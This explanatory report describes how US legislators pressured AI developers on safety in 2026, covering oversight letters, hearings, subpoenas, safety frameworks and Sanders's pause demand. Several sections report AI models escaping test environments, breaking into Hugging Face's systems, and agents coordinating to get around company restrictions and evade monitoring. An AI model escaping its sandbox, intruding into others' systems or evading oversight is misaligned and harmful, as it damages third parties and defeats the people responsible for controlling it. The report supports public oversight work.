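# How the US Congress presses AI companies on safety, and whether it works

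## Background on the companies, the two chambers and who can do what

Members of the US Congress press artificial intelligence (AI) companies on safety by writing them letters, questioning their executives at hearings, ordering them to hand over documents, and drafting bills or threatening to. Often they want a change in a company's conduct more than a new law, and they count on the company to act to avoid something worse. Congress relies heavily on this pressure because, as of December 2026, it has passed no general statute on the safety of the most capable AI models. The force of a demand depends on who makes it. A company can ignore a letter from a member of the party out of power, but it cannot lawfully ignore a valid subpoena, which is a committee's order to testify or produce documents.

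### The companies and their promises

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyze instead of doing one fixed job. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead among US companies. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the US, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, as developers of such models.

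The think tank defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. This makes it harder to draft a bill. The drafters have to set a threshold, perhaps based on the computing power used in training or on test results, and decide who will update it as the technology advances.

Most frontier developers publish a policy called a safety framework. A typical framework names a danger the company tests for, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It then describes the test result that would count as reaching that danger and lists what the company will do in response, such as tightening security or holding back the release. The company writes the policy, usually runs the tests itself, and can revise the policy later.

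A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires the company to make. It may appear in a safety framework, a reply to a senator or a joint statement with other companies. Much of what Congress has sought from AI companies takes this form, so the wording of a promise matters, and someone has to check whether the company kept it.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it can stop

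Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to a committee, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing on the bill and whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The chair can block a bill without a vote by not scheduling a markup.

A bill that clears committee needs floor time, when the full chamber can debate it and vote. In the House, the Speaker and other majority leaders control the schedule, and a simple majority passes a bill. Members can force a vote over the leadership's objection with a discharge petition, but that takes signatures from 218 of the 435 members, so the minority party needs some majority members to sign. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the schedule. The quickest way to pass a bill there is by unanimous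 consent, which a single senator can block by objecting. Without it, senators can prolong debate indefinitely, and ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 votes. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a bill with fewer than 60 supporters usually doesn't reach it.

Both chambers must approve identical text before a bill goes to the president. A chart by Heitshusen, Manning and Hutchinson of the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress, shows what can happen next. The president can sign the bill or veto it. If the president does neither within 10 days, the bill becomes law only if Congress is in session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

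The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), cautions that the process is rarely predictable and that many bills do not follow the usual sequence. One common departure that matters a good deal for AI is adding a provision to a larger bill that Congress is under pressure to pass. Congress has to pass certain bills every year, chiefly the 12 appropriations bills that fund the government, and it treats the annual defense authorization bill as nearly as urgent. A member who gets an AI provision into one of these bills does not need separate floor time for it, and a president who dislikes the provision has to veto the whole bill to stop it. But the provision must survive negotiations among leaders who mainly want the larger bill to pass and will drop anything that puts it at risk.

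### Who holds which power

The majority party in each chamber controls its committees and schedule. Majority and minority members can both write letters and introduce bills, but only the majority can call an official hearing, because only a committee or subcommittee chair can schedule one and the majority holds every chair.

Minority members cannot force a committee to hold a hearing, but they have some rights once one is under way. House and Senate rules give them a limited right to call witnesses. Every member of a House committee also gets up to five minutes to question each witness, which can be useful when the witness is a chief executive under oath.

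A committee can authorize a subpoena by majority vote. Most House committees also let their chair issue one without the approval of the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party), though the chair often has to consult or notify that member. On most Senate committees, the chair needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. A company therefore has less protection from a hostile chair in the House than in the Senate.

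In August 2026, after a series of AI security incidents, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and other House Democrats wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). As members of the minority, they could not call a hearing, so they wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to ask for one. They also sent the companies letters with numbered questions and a deadline of August 24. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI, which made it more newsworthy but did not make it binding. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and had spoken afterwards of a light-touch framework. On the day the letters went out, Stanciuc found no sign that Johnson had changed position.

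Courts have long accepted that Congress may seek information from private people and companies on a subject where it could legislate. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes oversight mainly as a way to make sure that laws work as intended and that the government administers them well. Almost no law covers frontier AI, so committees justify their demands on AI companies by their need for facts to write legislation.

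The table lists the main tools. The Government Accountability Office, in the last row, audits federal programs for Congress.

| Tool | Who can use it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight letter | Any member, alone or with others | None by itself; the company may decline to answer |
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee chair, so only the majority | Witnesses come by choice unless the committee subpoenas them; lying to the committee is a crime |
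| Subpoena | A committee by majority vote; most House chairs alone; most Senate chairs with the ranking member's agreement | Binding, though enforcement can be slow |
| Bill | Any member can introduce one; the majority decides whether it gets a vote | None until it becomes law, then binding |
| Condition in a must-pass spending or defense bill | Any member can propose one; committee and party leaders largely decide what stays in | Binding once the bill becomes law; conditions on spending usually last one fiscal year |
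| Request to the Government Accountability Office | Committee chairs and ranking members; other members can ask, with lower priority | None over companies; the office reports to Congress and makes recommendations to agencies |

The tools in the last two rows affect companies indirectly. A spending condition typically governs what a federal agency may do with its money, so it affects AI developers that sell to the government but may not affect those that don't. The Government Accountability Office can examine how an agency tests or buys AI models, but it has no general right to inspect a private developer's records. A ranking member can make a request to the office without the chair's consent, which is an advantage for the minority party.

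### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of November 2026, but Republicans control them until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The outgoing Republican majority in the Senate is 53 to 47 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). With the last Senate race decided, the Democratic caucus will have 56 seats (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026). Democrats had secured 258 of the 435 House seats by November 22 (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, 2026).

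| | Until January 3, 2027 | From January 3, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House majority | Republican | Democratic, with at least 258 of 435 seats |
| Senate majority | Republican, 53 to 47 | Democratic, 56 to 44 |
| Votes the Senate majority needs from the other party to reach 60 | 7 | 4 |
| President | Donald Trump, Republican | Donald Trump, Republican |

Democrats will gain investigative power by chairing every committee. Members who could only write letters in 2026 will be able to schedule hearings and, in most House committees, sign subpoenas without Republican help. NPR expects Robert Garcia of California to chair the House Oversight committee. Garcia responded publicly to the election result with "LAWYER UP," referring to the Trump administration, and the inquiries that NPR lists concern federal agencies and the president's business interests. Those inquiries will compete with AI for the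 committees' time, which works in the AI companies' favor.

Passing a law will remain hard. Even if every Democratic senator supports an AI safety bill, it needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and the president could still veto it. Trump said shortly before the election, "I'll become Mr. Veto," but added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, on the November 22 count, 32 Republican members of the House. So the election has made a subpoena much more likely, but a new law only somewhat more likely.

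Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again in the new Congress. An AI bill still in committee in December 2026 will almost certainly need to be reintroduced.

### The federal rules in force in December 2026

There is no general federal statute on frontier AI safety. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of departments led by Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Under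 the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Its threshold depends only on cyber capability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model. An earlier order, issued by President Joe Biden in October 2023, imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters noted in its review of the new order.

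Outsiders know little about how the framework works because the administration has kept it secret. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that an official said in early August that it was final. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that the White House had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Members of Congress who want to know what developers have agreed to do may have to get that information from the developers.

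There is also a dispute over whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing them from everyone, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review. They returned on July 1. Two weeks after the Commerce letter, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. A Center for American Progress piece and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) both call the result a licensing system in all but name, without explicit authority from Congress, but Conner wrote both, so they are not independent sources. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government made the request. Conner infers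 from the timing that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. Either way, the executive branch had shown that it could take a product off the market within days, while House Democrats could only send letters. If a company changed its behavior after June 2026, it may have been responding to the executive branch rather than to Congress.

States have gone further than Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that California and New York had both passed laws regulating frontier models. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A state may therefore require a company to keep a promise that is voluntary under federal law. Congress could undo this through preemption, its power to override state laws on the same subject. A bipartisan discussion draft that circulated in June would have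 temporarily suspended certain state AI laws. Companies that would rather follow one set of rules than fifty have a reason to want such a law, so legislators can bargain with them by offering it as well as by making threats.

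## Setting out the grounds: why legislators have threatened action

A member of Congress who threatens an AI company with a law has to explain why the company's own promises are not enough. Between July and November 2026, members pointed to security incidents at three companies, viruses researchers had designed with AI, and warnings from the companies' own employees. Some of these grounds are things a company did and later admitted, while others are forecasts, which are easier to dispute. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, combined several of them in a letter to three chief executives on August 10. He argued that the companies had already promised to stop in circumstances like these, a claim anyone can check against the companies' published policies.

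### Models that left their test environments

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic made a similar disclosure, and the two came about a week apart. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Meta then became the third company in two weeks to admit that a model had gone rogue, according to TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026).

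These incidents are the strongest grounds, because they had already happened and the companies had admitted them. They worried both parties. House Democrats sent the companies questions in August. On September 9, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the Hugging Face breach. Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behavior, and complained that it had "redacted many important details," according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

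Relying on these incidents is a problem, as the complaint about redactions suggests, because much of what Congress knows about them comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. A legislator who uses a voluntary disclosure against the company that made it may make other companies slower to disclose. This is an argument for compulsory incident reports, since companies required to report could not avoid attention by staying silent.

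In a September 3 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office gave a more alarming account of events at OpenAI. It said that more than 1,000 AI agents had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The delay supports the case against voluntary safety more than the breach does, because a safety framework only works if the company notices what its models are doing.

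Sanders had gone further in August, calling the Hugging Face intrusion "a clear violation of federal law." But the main federal hacking statute punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and it is an open question how it applies to a company that did not intend its model to break in.

### Viruses designed with AI

In early August, news broke that researchers had used AI to design new viruses from scratch. Sanders wrote that in the wrong hands, this kind of work could lead to biological weapons that kill tens of millions of people.

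This finding is weaker support for threatening particular companies. The researchers made the viruses deliberately, so no one had lost control of a model, and Sanders did not claim that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had supplied the AI. The finding is a stronger reason to test what models can do in biology. It also exposes a gap in President Trump's June executive order, whose threshold leaves out biology.

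### Warnings from inside the companies

Nolan (2026) reported on July 29 that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had asked for Washington's help in building a plan to slow AI down. By August 11 the number of workers had passed 1,300. In his letter, Sanders quoted their warning of a "real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them.

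Sanders described the petition as a call for "a pause button," which is fair but incomplete. The petitioners wanted the US government to help build an international mechanism for pacing development, so that companies and countries could slow down together, whereas Sanders demanded in his letter that three companies stop at once. A legislator can cite the petition as evidence that people who build these models are worried, but not as an endorsement of Sanders's demand.

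The next warning came on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human intelligence. Huamani reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

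In the posts, as reported, Coxon gave a judgment about where the companies were heading but did not describe a specific broken rule that a committee could investigate. The posts were useful to legislators because a company cannot easily claim that a researcher it employed does not understand the technology. Hubinger's reply is arguably better evidence than the resignation, since he still worked there and had less reason to criticize his employer.

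The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. The resignation may have helped gather support, but the push for a law had already begun. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. OpenAI released Astra, the model whose cyber capabilities had worried the company in August, on the same day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

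In late November the outlet Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) summarized the reporting and collected the reactions to it. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had spoken to Axios. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

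The senators who responded also wanted different things. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, while Sanders called for a halt to advanced AI development. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected mainly to delay and called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until next year. A legislator who cites the Axios reports must therefore argue separately for a particular remedy.

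A committee also cannot question anonymous sources, whereas someone like Coxon, who spoke under his own name, can testify and answer follow-up questions. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Axios had simply found a few disgruntled employees, but for a chair planning hearings in 2027, the November reports are most useful as a guide to which documents and witnesses to ask for.

### What voters fear

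Politicians have also begun to say that voters care about AI safety. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that voters hate the technology because they fear losing control. In August, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) described Sanders as increasing pressure on the industry before the midterm elections, with a message that some candidates were already adopting.

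Moore's remark is a politician's impression of the public mood, which is weaker evidence than a poll. Legislators who cite a poll should check how its question was worded. Someone may favor "safety rules" for AI and still oppose halting its development, particularly if the question mentions China or the cost to the economy. Support for rules in general is therefore poor evidence of support for a pause.

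### Sanders's letter of August 10

Sanders addressed the letter to Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies had all disclosed incidents. He did not write to Google, although staff at its DeepMind unit had joined the petition. Sanders (2026) described the incidents, the viruses and the employees' warning, then quoted a pledge from each company. He told them to "stand by your words" and pause AI development, and wrote that if they did not act, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will."

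The argument is that each company promised to stop developing its models if they became too dangerous to control, and that the models have now become that dangerous. If both claims are true, a company that carries on is breaking its word, and Congress has good reason to replace the promise with a law. This is a clever way to press a company, because the company cannot complain that an ill-informed politician invented the standard. In *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, Stanciuc (2026) similarly argued that Sanders was asking the companies to accept a principle they had published themselves.

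The first premise holds only if the pledges were still in force. The second depends on how each company defines the danger that would make it stop. Sanders asserted that AI capabilities "HAVE reached a critical threshold" and quoted the head of the CIA, who had likened AI models to "digital nuclear weapons." The comparison conveys alarm but doesn't show that any model met a company's definition. The table shows how each policy stood on the day of the letter.

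| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge Sanders quoted | "halt further development" (2025) | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (2023) | "stop development" (2025) |
| Still in force on August 10? | Yes | No; Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 | No; Meta replaced it in April 2026 |
| What would stop or delay development | A model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | A model can automate AI research, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or knows that its competitors have strong safeguards | A model reaches the critical level, and safeguards have not brought the risk down far enough |
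| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Had a model met the threshold? | Possibly; OpenAI could not rule it out | Sanders cited no evidence of it | Sanders cited no evidence of it |

#### OpenAI

Sanders's case is strongest against OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the words he quoted, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level and a more dangerous Critical level. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

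In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own threshold. Whether the Hugging Face breach counts depends on how well defended the target was, how new the method was, and how much direction the model had, which outsiders could not determine from the definition alone.

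On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI also said that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Sanders did not mention Astra in his letter three days later, although the announcement was the most direct support available for his second premise.

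OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" differs from "has reached." The framework requires additional safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, but it requires a halt only for one that has reached it. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level, and no outsider has a vote. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

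The opposite reading is also reasonable. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by August 2026, and the version in force left the safeguards for that level to be specified later. If Astra was Critical, the halt therefore applied immediately. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. A cautious company might have stopped everything until it could rule out the danger, but the framework did not clearly require OpenAI to do that.

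Sanders also made the pledge sound a little firmer than it was. He paraphrased it as a promise to halt development until strong safeguards were in place, but the halt provision lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* such safeguards, even if it has not yet implemented them. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is under development, so OpenAI would soon have to implement them.

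It is hard to say whether OpenAI had weakened the pledge since first making it. In the first version, a beta from December 2023, OpenAI allowed itself to continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI judges the model's capability without counting safeguards, but may resume work once it has developed suitable ones. Neither rule is plainly stricter. However, the 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company develops or releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other company.

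Eight days after the letter, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which put the wording in doubt again. The policy largely dates from 2023, which is a good reason to update it. But when a company rewrites a stopping rule just as the rule begins to constrain it, people may suspect that the new rule will be easier to meet.

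#### Anthropic

Sanders quoted a promise that Anthropic had already withdrawn. The company made it in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped it in a complete rewrite on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was in force on August 10, sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

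A narrower commitment to delay survives in an appendix. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model could do so by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, the pace of AI progress could double, with automated research as a plausible cause. Even then, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations:

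- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

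Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries people like Coxon. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision about development. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous competitors' models are.

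Sanders's letter did not establish that Anthropic had to pause under its policy as it stood. A model's escape from a test environment shows that Anthropic's controls can fail, but not that the model can do the work of the company's entire research staff, as this threshold required.

People disagree about how firm the original promise was. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's early statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety work falls behind. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. After the rewrite, the blogger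 thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Sanders therefore had good reason to treat the 2023 text as a promise, but he was wrong to imply that it was still in force.

When Anthropic made the change, it argued that if one company pauses while less careful ones continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) also cited the limits of its own tests, which often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and slow government action on AI safety. In a statement to Business Insider, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

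Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage governments to impose similar rules on everyone. It gave their failure to do so as one reason for promising less, so Congress was part of the explanation. Critics may think this a convenient excuse, and competition alone might have produced the same result. Still, it suggests that legislators can't count on voluntary commitments to hold without their involvement, at least when keeping one becomes expensive.

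#### Meta

Meta's pledge had also changed. In its February 2025 framework, Meta (2025) promised to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the danger. In April 2026, it replaced this with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The sentence that Sanders quoted now ends with a promise to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1." In that table, the heading for a critical model has changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations."

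Under the new text, Meta may still in effect have to halt development of a critical model, so the change is less serious than it looks. Meta may continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and put working safeguards in place that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The new version also widened the definition of a critical model. The old definition covered a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The new one also covers a model whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, and it adds loss of human control to the dangers Meta considers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework, described it as more rigorous.

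Meta gave itself more discretion in other respects. The old policy let only a small number of experts access a critical model, while the new one calls for "heightened access controls." The table also allows development to proceed when catastrophic risk is at "acceptable levels." Meta's own executives judge what is acceptable, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model its risk level. On balance, the trigger became easier to reach and the consequence less definite, so the policy as a whole is not simply weaker or stronger.

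Meta's incident does not show whether one of its models had reached the critical level. The framework's loss-of-control scenarios involve models that outpace the company's testing, behave differently in tests, or disable or evade its monitoring. An escape from a test environment might be a sign of one of these, but Sanders did not identify a model or a scenario.

#### What was left of the argument

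Of the three pledges Sanders quoted, only OpenAI's was still in force as quoted, and he omitted the best evidence for it. The September 3 press release repeated all three quotations without mentioning that Anthropic and Meta had replaced their pledges. It also claimed that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honor their words. That claim was too strong, because OpenAI had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training and put its largest planned run of one kind on hold.

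Sanders could have made a stronger case by pointing out that two of the companies had rewritten their stopping rules within six months of his letter, without needing anyone's permission. That supports legislation more directly than the charge that they were ignoring promises still in force, and it is harder to rebut because the old and new texts are public. An aide drafting a similar letter could quote both versions and ask the company to explain the difference.

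### The replies

None of the companies agreed to the general pause Sanders demanded, but none argued that the risks were imaginary. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in September that the US needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation." Business Standard reported that the company wanted Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. Such a law would be much milder than the one Sanders threatened and would let companies keep building. A national standard could also spare OpenAI from having to follow different rules in different states.

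In September, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the industry to pace AI development. Some lawmakers thought this was not enough and asked for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026).

There is also a case for leaving the details to the companies, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company found that the capability levels it had set in advance were much more ambiguous than expected, and that lists of required safeguards were too rigid for future models. Congress would face the same difficulty with less technical knowledge, and it cannot amend a statute as quickly as a company can amend a policy. This is a good reason to give a regulator or outside assessors some discretion, but a less convincing reason to rely on the companies alone, because a company that can correct a mistaken threshold can also drop one it finds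 inconvenient.

The petitioners' objection is central to Sanders's demand. They think no lab can risk slowing down alone, because its competitors would move ahead. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an earlier press release from Sanders's office, quotes two company leaders who have said much the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition.

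These offers commit the companies to little, because no company can meet the condition by itself. But they also give Congress a role, because a law, unlike a letter to three companies, can require every US developer to slow down at the same time. The objection therefore counts against the voluntary pause that Sanders requested in August and in favor of the bill he announced in September. That bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

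Sanders and Casar's bill would not pause AI development in China. President Trump and others argue that regulation would cripple US companies competing with Chinese ones. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "overly precautionary" AI rules and stressed the US commitment to staying dominant in the technology, according to TechSpot's report on the letter. Sanders and Casar respond that their bill would direct the US to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But the pause would take effect whether or not China agreed, so Chinese developers could catch up while US companies were paused.

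The strength of this argument depends on the rule. It is a serious objection to a long pause that binds only American companies, but a much weaker one to a duty to report incidents or admit independent testers, which need not slow a company down by much. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic also showed that the administration does not always treat the race with China as decisive. Supporters of a pause reject the assumption that the first country to build a superintelligent system would benefit from it. They argue that being first would be no advantage if the developers could not control the system. The two sides therefore disagree less about China than about how likely that loss of control is.

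## Asking by letter

An oversight letter is the easiest way for a member of Congress to press an AI company, because it needs no vote, no committee and no agreement from the other party. Most oversight letters mainly ask for information, though Bernie Sanders used his August 10 letter to demand a pause. Members hope to get written answers that they can compare with whatever comes out later.

### How a letter works

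A member's staff draft the letter and circulate it for colleagues to sign. A long list of signatures shows that many members share the concern, but a company's lawyers will probably care more about which committees the signers sit on. Greg Casar, who led the House letters in August, serves on the House Oversight committee (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). His party will control that committee from January 2027.

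A letter carries more weight when its author writes for a committee. In May 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Oversight Committee, wrote to OpenAI about conflicts of interest among its directors and officers. Comer (2026) cited the committee's authority to investigate "any matter" at "any time" and told the company to arrange with committee staff to deliver documents. The letter was still a request, but a chair who gets no answer can issue a subpoena.

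The main federal law against false statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001) covers a committee's investigation but generally doesn't cover an inquiry by a member acting alone. A company that lies in reply to a letter from a chair who has opened an investigation may therefore be committing a crime, but telling the same lie to a minority member probably isn't a crime under that law.

Numbered questions let a reader match each answer to its question and spot the gaps. The deadline for a reply is usually two or three weeks away. Missing the deadline has no legal consequence, but reporters can ask on that date whether the company has replied. Members often publish the letter on the day they send it, so that failing to reply will embarrass the company.

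A company that ignores a letter mainly risks embarrassment and giving members an argument for a subpoena or a law. Answering is risky too. By September, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader inquiry, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Anything OpenAI wrote to Congress could end up in those cases, so its lawyers had good reason to keep the answers short.

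### Questions that can be checked

A question is checkable if someone outside the company could catch a false answer. The answer is usually a fact about a stated period, such as a date, a number or a name. The question works best when someone else also knows the answer.

The House letter to OpenAI, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published in full, contains good and bad questions. Question 11 is a good one. In it, the members asked how and at what level OpenAI had classified the models involved under its Preparedness Framework, when it had done so, and who had made the classification. They also asked whether the safeguards required at that level were in place before the test began. Each part has one right answer, and anyone can compare OpenAI's reply with the framework and the company's earlier statements about its models.

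In question 7 they asked OpenAI to commit to "the necessary guardrails to guarantee an incident like this does not happen again." OpenAI could have said yes without naming any guardrails, and nobody could honestly give that guarantee. It would have been better to ask which test environments could still reach the internet, who could order a shutdown, and by what date each new control would be working.

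Question 7 also combines several requests. The members asked what steps OpenAI was taking and whether it would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself before the guardrails existed. A company can answer the easiest part of such a question at length and skip the rest, so it's better to number each request separately.

Copying questions from one letter to another can also cause problems. In their letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the members asked whether "this forthcoming model" would undergo new safety tests, but they hadn't mentioned any forthcoming model. The phrase makes sense in the OpenAI letter, where they had just asked about a model that OpenAI was reportedly about to show the White House. This small mistake gave Anthropic an easy excuse not to answer.

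The most carefully prepared question was number 16 to Anthropic. The company had blamed its incidents on faulty test setups rather than the models' goals, on the grounds that the models believed their internet access was simulated. The evidence for that belief appeared to be the models' written reasoning. The members pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behavior. They asked whether the company had checked in any other way that the models held this belief, for example by examining their internal activity or rerunning the test under changed conditions. A "no" would have weakened Anthropic's explanation.

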